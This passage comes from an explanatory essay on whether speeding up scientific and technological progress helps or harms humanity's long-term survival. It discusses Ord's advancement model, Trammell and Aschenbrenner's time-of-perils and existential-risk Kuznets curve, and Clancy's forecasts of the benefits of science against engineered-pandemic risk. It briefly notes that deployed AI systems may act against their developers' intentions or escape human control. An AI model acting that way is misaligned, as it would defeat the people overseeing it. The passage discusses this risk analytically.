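The last column differs so much because an advancement loses only a year at today's low level, while an endogenous speed-up also shortens the excellent years later. For a speed-up, the chance of an exogenous end has to exceed *v̄* divided by *v*(τ), which is close to one whenever humanity spends most of its existence near its final level. The possibility of an exogenous end can therefore help justify advancements much more easily than speed-ups.

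Real speed-ups may be rare, though. Farming made later progress much faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Introducing it earlier would therefore have been an advancement, because it would only have brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. Historians disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened eventually if it hadn't started as it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it is a better candidate for a speed-up. Support for science mainly produces advancements, because most scientific discoveries are like Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented anyway.

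### Why a small reduction in risk is worth so much

The value of an advancement doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. If all progress comes a year sooner, people skip one year and may gain another later, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. The value of reducing a near-term existential risk does depend on the future's length, because it makes that whole future more likely. For example, raising humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of everything afterwards by 1.25%.

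In the example, the whole future is worth 9 million units, so a one-in-a-million improvement in survival is worth 9 units, the same as the best result from advancing progress by one year. Ord makes this comparison for a future of a million years, the lifespan of a typical species. The improvement in survival seems to him much more achievable than the one-year advancement. If humanity could last a billion years, an improvement of one in a billion would be enough to match a one-year advancement.

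*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares the benefit of developing technology sooner with the benefit of reducing existential risk. By its most conservative estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second that people delay settling the local supercluster of galaxies. This is a reason to develop technology quickly, but reducing existential risk matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

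The exception is if value grew exponentially up to an exogenous end, because an advancement would then make every later year better by the same proportion. With growth of 2% a year, advancing progress by a year would improve the whole future by 2%, and few reductions in risk could improve it as much. Ord accepts this in his summary of the chapter, in the EA Forum's *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, but thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run. Even a civilisation spreading through space in every direction would gain resources only in proportion to the volume it had reached, which grows much more slowly than an exponential.

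### Impatience

Many economic models assume pure time preference, which means they give a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Someone who accepts this assumption can welcome an advancement that makes humanity end a year earlier, because the improvements come soon and the lost year is far away. At a rate of 3% a year, losing a year worth 10 units 1,000 years from now counts today as a loss of about 1.5 trillionths of a unit.

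Ord agrees that time preference changes the answer, but he finds it troubling that advocates of progress would then have to say progress is good only because society cares little about the people alive at the end. He also doubts that people have this preference when the benefits go to others. In experiments he cites, people were roughly indifferent to when their children or future generations received a benefit.

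A better reason to discount the future is that humanity may not be there to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish this risk from people's own mortality. A selfish person discounts for both risks, because either could kill them. A family that cares about its descendants can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. If the family's size stays constant and it has no other reason for impatience, its discount rate equals the annual probability of human extinction.

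Ord estimates existential risk at one in six per century. If all of that were extinction risk, the probability of extinction would be about 0.18% a year. Growiec and Prettner put the discount rate in macroeconomic models at around 5%, so extinction explains very little of it. Discounting for extinction doesn't answer Ord's objection either. An economist who uses a discount rate that doesn't depend on progress is already assuming that humanity's end is exogenous. If progress changes the risk, the discount rate has to change too, so the economist still has to work out how progress affects extinction.

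### Whose wellbeing counts

Adding up value over time requires each period to contribute separately to the total. Many views in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different people in them, allow this. They include the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and a view that adds up the average wellbeing at each moment. According to Ord, the negative result for an endogenous end holds on any view on which a future with lower total and average wellbeing is worse.

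Ord averages over the period from now until the original end date, including the empty year after humanity has gone. Someone who instead cared only about the average wellbeing of everybody who ever lives could reach the opposite verdict, because leaving out a below-average year raises that average. Ord's model excludes this view because the view makes the value of one year depend on how well people live in all the others. The view also implies, oddly, that a shorter history can be better simply because a decent year is missing from it.

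The answer also changes for people who care only about those already alive. If humanity's end is distant, most people alive today will die long before it, so they would lose nothing if it came a year sooner, and they would benefit from earlier medicine and prosperity. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. This would be a vast disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so on this view safety has to be weighed against other aims, including faster progress.

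More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the same view to artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He supposes that such a system could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average person's expected life unless the chance of it killing everyone were above about 97%. He deliberately leaves out future generations. If they are included, a much smaller risk could outweigh the extra years, because extinction would also prevent every later life.

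The present year could have negative value. One reader of Ord's paper argued that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. If the present year is worth −1 instead of +1, skipping it gains 1 unit even with an endogenous end. Ord replied that this could well be correct but is very different from the usual case for progress. The argument also assumes that progress, rather than the passage of time, will end factory farming.

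### Stagnation and steady growth

Many advocates of progress fear that it will stop altogether. Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress movement, which promotes scientific, technological and economic advance, describes this fear in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with Clara Collier. He regards progress as fragile because inventive periods soon died out for most of history, and the industrial revolution was the first that kept going. He also sees signs that technological and economic progress has slowed in the past fifty years or so.

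Ord accepts that progress may be better than stasis, even if it eventually causes humanity's end, because that is a different question from whether progress should come sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stagnant humanity would last a million years at today's level of 1 unit a year, for a total of 1 million units. A humanity that keeps progressing might destroy itself after 200,000 years but average 9 units a year, for a total of 1.8 million. Progress is much better in this case, even though humanity's future is 800,000 years shorter. But advancing all that progress by a year would still lose 1 unit, because the end it causes would also come a year sooner.

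The value of a grant to science depends greatly on whether it helps to prevent stagnation or merely speeds things up. If research were about to collapse, support would keep humanity on the better path. If research would continue anyway, extra support would mostly be an advancement. One reader of Ord's paper described an argument from earlier debates that a society can't stay level for long, so one that stops advancing will start to decline and become more vulnerable to both natural and self-made disasters. The reader wasn't convinced overall, but no longer thought the argument easy to dismiss. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that progress should go faster than it already does.

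A related claim is that the world is more stable when the economy grows by a steady 3–5% a year. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it would be a reason for faster growth when the rate is 2% and might be a reason against it when the rate is already 5%. If progress also brings humanity's end closer, the argument shows at most that people have to accept a shorter future to avoid collapse.

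### Replies from people who favour progress

The most direct published reply is a blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*. It argues that a civilisation which destroys itself probably never spread far beyond its home planet and was probably badly governed. It also ended before an outside cause could end it. Civilisations that are ended by outside causes should therefore contain much more value. Even if both kinds of future are equally likely, most of the value at stake is in the second kind, where faster progress helps, so people should try to speed up progress.

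This only partly supports Ord's own way of rescuing the case for progress. The post compares the total value of the two kinds of future, but the gain from an advancement depends on value per year at the end. A civilisation that lasted a billion years at today's level would have enormous total value, but it would gain nothing from arriving a year early. The point about spreading through space is more useful, because a civilisation with many inhabited planets could have an extremely good final year.

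The author also describes how the bet could fail. Endogenous ends might be 15 times as likely as exogenous ones, while futures with exogenous ends might be only 10 times as valuable. If "10 times as valuable" means that the final years of those futures are 10 times as good as the present, Ord's formula also implies that the bet fails, because the chance of an exogenous end is one in 16, or about 6%, which is below the 10% threshold. The author adds that faster progress could make a self-inflicted end more likely. This is a more serious difficulty because the threshold assumes that the advancement doesn't change that probability.

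Another reader objected that the effects of anything people do now will fade within a few centuries at most. Ord answered that the quality of life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed and hardly at all on the date, so a head start could last. The model works with either view. If the head start disappears at some later time, its value is its length multiplied by the difference in value between a year at that time and a year now. If it disappears after 200 years, when a year is worth 3 units compared with 1 now, a one-year advancement is worth +2, whether humanity's eventual end is exogenous or endogenous. But humanity has to survive those 200 years, which is far from certain at a risk of one in six per century.

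Crawford isn't replying to Ord's paper, but he describes a general distrust of such models among his colleagues. Many people in the progress movement think nobody has any idea what the distant future holds or can influence it in a controlled way. This is a reasonable doubt about any estimate of *v*(τ). It also undermines the claim that a head start will benefit people for ever, so advocates of progress can appeal only to the benefits to the next few generations, which are real but modest by longtermist standards.

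In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), the economist Tyler Cowen, a prominent defender of growth, puts special weight on the costs of extinction rather than simply maximising expected value. He says he would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. An advancement could pass the 10% threshold while being nearly 90% likely to make the future worse, but the stakes are much smaller than in Cowen's bet because the loss in Ord's model is one year, not the galaxy. Cowen's caution becomes relevant if faster progress changes the chance of extinction as well as its date.

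### Pushing science ahead on its own

In Ord's model, morals and institutions advance along with science, whereas his 2017 remark was about science alone. If science advanced by a year and the rest of civilisation didn't, the curve would change shape instead of simply shifting left, and neither +9 nor −1 would be right. Ord expects areas that lag behind to slow further progress in the one that is ahead, so science might soon lose part of its head start.

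Speeding up science alone could also change humanity's chance of survival, and this could easily matter more than everything else. In the million-year example, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth at most 9 units, and an increase in existential risk of one in a million would cancel that benefit. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century averages about one in 600 per year. A relative rise of less than a tenth of one per cent in a single year's risk would therefore cancel the benefit, and an equally small fall would double it.

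Ord concludes that work on progress can rival work on existential risk only through indirect effects, such as bringing forward defensive technologies or collective wisdom. For anyone who gives future generations full weight, the 2017 guess about risk therefore matters more than how much sooner science could make people better off.

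## When faster technology shortens the period of danger

New technology could make the next few decades more dangerous and still improve humanity's chance of surviving in the long run, if it also ends the danger sooner. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner have turned this idea into the most developed argument against Ord's guess. They suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", a limited period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe.

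The argument has changed over several versions. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) modelled an economy that can direct research towards consumer goods or safety. In that draft, and in a revision by Aschenbrenner (2020), faster growth raised the risk at first but improved humanity's chances in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument around the time humanity spends at each level of technology, which takes very little economics to explain. In the newest version, which appeared in December 2025 and is also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development makes people both richer and safer.

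### Time spent in danger

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e to the power of −*X*. As an invented example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for the next 100 years and zero afterwards. Then *X* is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving.

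Bostrom distinguished two sources of such risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear weapons ready to launch. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from developing something new. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. The American scientists who feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere were worried about a transition risk.

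If all the risk is state risk, speed helps. Write the hazard at technology level *A* as *h*(*A*), and the speed at which technology is advancing when it passes that level as *s*(*A*). Humanity spends a time of d*A*/*s*(*A*) on the small step from *A* to *A* + d*A*, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*(*t*)) d*t* = ∫ *h*(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*.

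Humanity passes through the same levels at any speed, and the speed appears only in the denominator. Moving faster through any level therefore lowers *X*, as long as *X* is finite. In the example, doubling the pace shortens the dangerous period from 100 years to 50, which lowers *X* to 0.1 and raises the chance of survival to 90%.

This is true even if each new level is more dangerous than the last. People living through the acceleration would see the yearly hazard rise sooner and might reasonably think the acceleration was a mistake, but they would be seeing only part of the hazard curve. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner pointed out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, while concern for humanity's long-term survival favours speeding it up.

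The benefit depends on humanity keeping its head start until the danger is over. Suppose extra research brought dangerous technologies forward by ten years, but the head start then faded and safety arrived on its original date. The dangerous period would last 110 years and the chance of survival would fall to 80%. Anyone who thinks the effects of present actions will fade within a few centuries, as one of Ord's readers did, can't assume that supporting science today would shorten the dangerous period.

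Speed also doesn't help much if technology never becomes safe. *X* is then usually infinite at any pace, so humanity is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. A permanent speed-up can occasionally make *X* finite. For example, if the hazard is 1/*A*, the total risk is infinite when technology grows in proportion to time but finite when it grows with the square of time. A temporary acceleration can't make *X* finite, and it may bring the catastrophe sooner.

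### Standing still

Permanent stagnation is fatal if any state risk remains. If technology in the example stopped halfway, the hazard would stay at 0.2% a year for ever. The chance of surviving would be about 14% over the next 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 over 5,000. Going backwards wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard was probably much lower. People would then have to live through the past century again, including its nuclear standoffs, and if this happened often enough, they would presumably fail to survive one of the repeats.

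William MacAskill, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. Staying still would only tire the climber out, so the safest course is to keep going to the top. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no clean alternative. MacAskill thinks stagnation is a real possibility because new ideas are getting harder to find and a shrinking population would have fewer researchers.

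How urgent this is depends on how dangerous existing technology is. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion that Aschenbrenner started in 2019, one reader expected the danger to fall sharply if invention stopped, since most of Ord's estimate for this century comes from technologies not yet developed. Trammell replied that Ord's figure was an average over the century and that the present hazard was much lower. Supposing it was 1% per century, he guessed that most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

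These illustrative figures support Trammell's side only in the very long run. At a risk of 0.8% per century, humanity would have to stagnate for about 2,300 years to face as much risk as Ord expects this century. A ten-year delay at 1% per century would add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and it would be worth it if people used the time to cut Ord's one-in-six risk by a relative 0.6%. MacAskill's argument against permanent stagnation is strong, but it is much weaker when applied to a ten-year slowdown.

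Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Ord also has to assume that the danger would persist if technology stood still. But governments could dismantle nuclear weapons or improve their relations without inventing anything, and if they did so steadily enough, a technologically stagnant world might survive.

### Danger from the act of invention

If invention itself is the source of danger, doubling the pace means humanity carries out the same risky experiments in half the time. If each experiment has a fixed risk, the yearly hazard doubles and *X* stays the same. But experiments may be more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. The table shows the result if the hazard rises with the square of the pace.

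| Pace and hazard | Years of danger | Hazard per year | *X* | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Double pace, pure state risk | 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Double pace, hazard proportional to pace | 50 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Double pace, hazard proportional to pace squared | 50 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 67% |

If the hazard is proportional to the pace raised to the power *n*, multiplying the pace by *m* multiplies the total hazard, *X*, by *m* to the power of *n* − 1. Acceleration therefore lowers the total if *n* is below 1 and raises it if *n* is above 1. In the economist Charles Jones's model of dangerous invention, *n* equals 1, so speed does not change the total.

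If all the risk in the example came from invention, and each advance carried a fixed risk, stopping progress halfway would leave *X* at 0.1 and the chance of survival at 90%. Slowing progress would leave the chance of survival at 82%, because people would still eventually carry out every experiment.

The real world probably has both sorts of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to artificial intelligence. A system already in use can act against its developers' intentions for as long as people keep running it, which is a state risk. Training a stronger system is a transition risk, because no one yet knows how it will behave. Slowing development adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. During a pause, the second risk stops but the first continues.

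When both risks are present, there can be a safest pace. Suppose the yearly hazard of 0.2% consists of 0.16 percentage points of state risk and 0.04 points of risk from invention, and that the risk from invention rises with the square of the pace. At *m* times the original pace, *X* = 0.16/*m* + 0.04*m*. This is lowest at double the original pace, where *X* is 0.16 and the chance of survival is 85%. At four times the original pace *X* is back to 0.2, and at half the original pace it is 0.34. If the original hazard were split equally between the two risks, the original pace would be the safest.

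The December 2025 version makes this point in general terms, saying that the safest growth rate may be finite but is always above zero if there is any state risk. The business newsletter 2PM quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) and takes it to mean that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. That goes too far, because a safest rate above zero could still be well below the present one. To find out, people would have to know how much of the hazard comes from invention and how steeply it rises with speed, and nobody has measured either.

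### Why richer people might buy more safety

The arithmetic so far gives no reason to expect the danger to end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one, which is that richer societies should be willing to give up more for safety. An extra pound of consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot, while staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Economists have described a similar pattern in pollution, which may get worse as a country industrialises and then improve once its people can afford to clean it up. They call this an environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their version an existential risk Kuznets curve.

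In their 2024 model, the technology level *A* is the most that people could consume. They consume a fraction *x* of it and give up the rest to reduce risk, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for early detection of pandemics. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. But β is larger than α, so they can always make the world safer by keeping consumption at its present level and spending all the gains from growth on protection.

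An imaginary planner then chooses *x* to give people the best lives over time, with less weight on later benefits. At first the planner sacrifices nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, such sacrifices become worthwhile and the hazard begins to fall.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next pound, γ is 1, and if the value falls by more than half, γ is higher. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The planner balances the benefit of consuming 1% more against the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. When γ is above 1, that benefit keeps shrinking as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so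 the planner has to keep lowering the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research.

A simulation of the model starts in 1949 and puts the hazard at about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises until around the middle of this century and then starts to fall, eventually by about 0.4% a year. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If the whole world jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten risky years. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so this result doesn't depend on caring much about distant generations.

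In the model, shortening the period of danger does raise the chance of survival, but a funder could raise it only slightly. Ord thinks even a very good opportunity to advance progress would speed it up by only days, and skipping a single day of danger would raise the chance of survival by about two in a million. That would still be valuable to someone who expects a very long future, but only if all of civilisation advanced together.

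Slow growth may not be enough to save humanity. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage each year, that power would have to be above 5 with the simulation's figures. Otherwise people would get rich too slowly, and the remaining risk would add up without limit. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful today, because the planner has a better future to lose.

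Good policy can even reverse the worst result in the table, where the hazard rises with the square of the pace, if the planner has already begun making sacrifices. With the simulation's other figures, briefly doubling the pace would then lower the risk at each level of technology by about a third instead of doubling it. But people would have to cut their consumption by about 43% for as long as the faster pace lasted, and no government has tried anything similar to make research safe.

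The result also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are operating. By contrast, each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this part of their work as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

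### When safety keeps its own calendar

All of this assumes that faster technological growth also brings protections sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. In it, technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where a higher *k* means faster growth, and always adds to the danger. Policies and other protections improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, multiplying the hazard by (1 + *t*)^−2. The hazard is therefore (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2).

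Adding this up over all future time gives *X* = 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. If technology stands still, *k* is 0, *X* is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving. At *k* = 0.5 the chance is 14%, and at *k* = 0.9 it is about one in 22,000. If *k* is 1 or more, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is now safer than any amount of growth, although it made a catastrophe certain when the hazard depended only on technology.

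Supporting science on its own looks much like raising *k*. The protections in the counterexample could be treaties, competent regulators or habits of cooperation between governments, and more money for laboratories would not by itself bring any of these about sooner. In the example of a dangerous century, suppose the danger ends after 100 years because institutions need that long to mature. Doubling the pace of technology would then not shorten the period of danger. If the more advanced technology also raised the average hazard to 0.3% a year, the chance of survival would fall from 82% to 74%.

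Institutions mostly respond to new dangers rather than follow a fixed schedule. Governments had no reason to negotiate limits on nuclear tests before anybody had tested a bomb. But they took 18 years after the first test to agree on a treaty, whereas the United States had built the bomb in a few years. If safety measures follow technology only after a long delay, faster technological progress means that people spend more of the dangerous period without them.

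Delay can also reduce risk in Gan's model by giving people time to learn. In Gan's main scenario, an artificial intelligence company that develops new systems at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if the company first spends some months entirely on safety research, then follows the same development path while still devoting its spare computing power to safety. These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements and depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. But they show how a slower path can be much safer when protection takes time to build.

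Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their basic result applies only to a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard moves forward together. They also say it may well be better to speed up vaccines and hold back techniques for engineering viruses than to speed up or slow down research as a whole. Ord was talking about science alone, so someone could accept their theorem and still agree with him.

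### Competition and neglect

The planner in the Kuznets curve model acts for the whole world, and the researcher Carl Shulman thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. In a criticism of the 2020 version, quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he pointed out that a world run by such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear war and so would have no nuclear arsenals. It would also have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 early. Actual governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become.

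Shulman's criticism covers both neglect and competition, and competition is the harder problem for the model. A government that ignores most of the benefit of safety would still want more safety as its people got richer. If the planner counted only a twentieth of the benefit, roughly the share of an American government that cared only about its own citizens, the simulation's figures imply a hazard about 11 times as high at a given advanced level of technology. That could easily ruin humanity's chances, but the hazard would still eventually fall. With military competition, the hazard may not fall, because a richer country can afford more weapons as well as more safety, and its rivals will want to keep up.

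In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect these risks even by the standards of ordinary cost–benefit analysis that gives no special weight to future generations. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work that also targets smaller disasters. They observe that people spent nothing 300 years ago, because hardly anyone had thought of such a catastrophe. Spending has therefore risen with wealth, as the Kuznets curve requires, but this is very weak evidence that it will rise fast enough.

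Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their conclusion, but think it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh a potentially large benefit. Alex Holness-Tofts and a co-author were more cautious about the 2020 version in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which they wrote with advice from Trammell. They found some common objections weak but others strong, and didn't think the 2020 version should change readers' views much. Later versions rely less on that model, but their conclusion still depends on safety catching up with technology, and competition between governments is one of the main reasons to doubt that it will.

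### Whether the danger will end

Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a time of perils. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that, on many assumptions, people who think existential risk is high should place less value on reducing it. If the risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century forever, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more, because the same danger would return in the next. Reducing the present risk has enormous value only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk afterwards fell to one in 10,000 per century, for example, removing this century's risk would add well over a thousand centuries.

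Ord also needs the danger to be temporary, because his case for putting survival first depends on a long future. He therefore can't answer Trammell and Aschenbrenner by saying that the world will always be as dangerous as it is now, but he can say that ending the danger will depend mainly on wisdom and institutions, which speeding up science would not produce any sooner.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, an online account of his paper. He objects that the 2020 model linked risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. People might become less eager to consume more but keep inventing dangerous things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that the hazard rises directly with technology, and they believe the new version withstands his criticism.

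The new model still requires β to be larger than α, which means that the wealth from growth must always be enough to buy protection that makes up for the new dangers. This is plausible for pandemics if better vaccines and detection can keep up with engineered viruses. It may not hold for a weapon that no amount of spending can defend against. If β is not larger than α, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model implies that people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, and faster growth would not improve their chances.

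## Estimates that weigh the benefits of science against its dangers

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy tried to measure the benefits and dangers of science in the same units. Clancy led a programme at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to make scientific institutions more effective. Some people there worried that this work might also hasten the discovery of new ways to engineer pandemics. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he was at first frustrated that anyone questioned the value of science, but came to think that taking it for granted was a mistake. His estimate counts health and income as well as risk, whereas Ord's remark was only about risk.

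### What a year of science contributes

Clancy compares the world on its present course with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. During the pause, engineers keep developing technology from existing knowledge. The difference between the two worlds is the value of a year of science, and he assumes that an extra year of science would have about the same value.

Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person in the world, with 20 years for it to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for the technology to spread. The dangers could arrive much sooner, because a virus made in one advanced laboratory could spread across the world in weeks.

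Clancy assumes that technology raises incomes by 1% a year and that a pause in science would eventually cut this to 0.75% for one year. Inventions that use science directly account for about 30% of the value of new technology, and he guesses that a pause would halve progress on them. Inventions that use science indirectly account for another 50% and would lose a fifth of their progress. The total loss is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25 of a year's progress, so people would be 0.25% poorer from then on. The shares come from patents, but the effects of a pause are mostly his judgement.

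World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year. Clancy credits science with 56% of this, partly because science also makes countries richer, and richer people live longer. A year of science therefore adds about ten weeks to the average life.

To compare money with health, he assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% rise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A healthy year of life today is worth 2 units on this scale, the same as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year.

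Clancy gives people equal weight whenever they are born, but he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being useful. Most of this, 1.6 percentage points, is the chance of artificial intelligence that transforms society, and the rest covers extinction and other breaks in economic history. That leaves a 22% chance that no such change happens in the 74 years before the benefits arrive. This assumption is also why a delay could be worthwhile. If society were transformed before the dangerous biology arrived, perhaps by AI that could defend against engineered viruses, people might never have to face it.

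### The forecasting tournament

Clancy borrows the phrase "time of perils" but uses it more narrowly than Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, to mean a future period in which advances in biology make engineered pandemics more likely. He leaves out the risk of AI escaping human control because companies, not universities, are driving progress in AI.

His figures for the danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About 170 people took part, roughly half of them experts on particular risks and half superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 59 questions alone, discussed their answers within their own group, argued with the other group, and then read what other teams had concluded, revising their forecasts at each stage. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on nearer-term questions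 and for predicting what other participants would say. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the lead author of the tournament's report, says that people debating policy rarely state how likely they think these risks are. He wanted to give them explicit estimates to start from, though both the experts and the superforecasters might be wrong.

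These are the median forecasts for engineered pathogens. The experts specialize in biological risk, and there were only 14 of them, compared with up to 89 superforecasters.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Kills more than 1% of humanity by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.85% | 4% |
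| Causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than three for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity by 2100, but by a factor of 100 for extinction. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is higher than either group's estimate for extinction, though it also covers disasters that leave survivors.

Clancy needs yearly risks, so he assumes that the danger jumps in about 2037 or 2038 and looks for rates that roughly reproduce the forecasts. He also assumes that a pandemic that killed between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that a worse one that left survivors would kill 20%. From the superforecasters' answers, he calculates that new biology will add 0.0021 percentage points to a person's yearly chance of dying, equivalent to an extra COVID-19 every 48 years. From the experts'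 answers, he gets 0.0385 points, or an extra COVID-19 every two and a half years. The yearly risk of extinction during the dangerous period is one in 625,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 4,375 on the experts'. More than half of the extra mortality on the experts' figures comes from this risk of extinction.

### A simplified calculation

Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. The parent could delay the danger for a year by pausing science. Let *d* be the extra yearly chance of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss from a year of danger is 2*d* lifetimes.

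Because the benefits take so long to arrive, only the grandchild receives them. An extra 0.25% of income is worth 0.0025 units a year, and a year of life is worth 2 units, so the grandchild's lifetime is worth 0.125% more. Living longer adds about 0.26%. Science is worth having if

2*d* < 0.125% + 0.26%,

which means that *d* has to be below about 0.19%. The experts' figure is a fifth of this, and the superforecasters' is about one ninetieth.

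The limit depends on how long the benefits last. If the parent also counts a great-grandchild who benefits equally, a year of danger loses 3*d* lifetimes and two people gain, so the limit rises to about 0.26%. If the benefits faded after one generation, counting more descendants would lower the limit instead.

### Results if civilisation survives

The full calculation adds up everyone's wellbeing over time. Clancy divides the result by the $357 billion that he estimates the world spends on science each year, then compares the benefit per dollar with that of giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000. In the table, a return of 68 means a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as the gift.

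| | No new danger | Superforecasters' risk | Experts' risk | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple health model | 331 | 326 | 239 | 0.15% |
| More realistic health model | 69 | 68 | 48 | 0.13% |

In the simple model, a pause in science leaves death rates slightly higher and population growth permanently slower, so the loss keeps growing. In the realistic model, the same number of people are born each year whatever happens to science, and medical progress gradually slows as more people approach the age of 120. Clancy prefers the realistic model and puts the return at roughly 60 to 70. He gave 220 in his online summary of the earlier 2023 version, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*. Such large changes are a good reason not to rely on the exact return, but the break-even risk changes little between the two models. A pandemic would have to kill half of humanity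 about every 380 years to reach a risk of 0.13%.

The timing of the danger also matters little. If the danger started immediately instead of in 15 years, the simple model's return on the experts' figures would fall only from 239 to 227. As long as civilisation survives, the benefits of science far outweigh its dangers on both sets of forecasts.

### Results if civilisation might end

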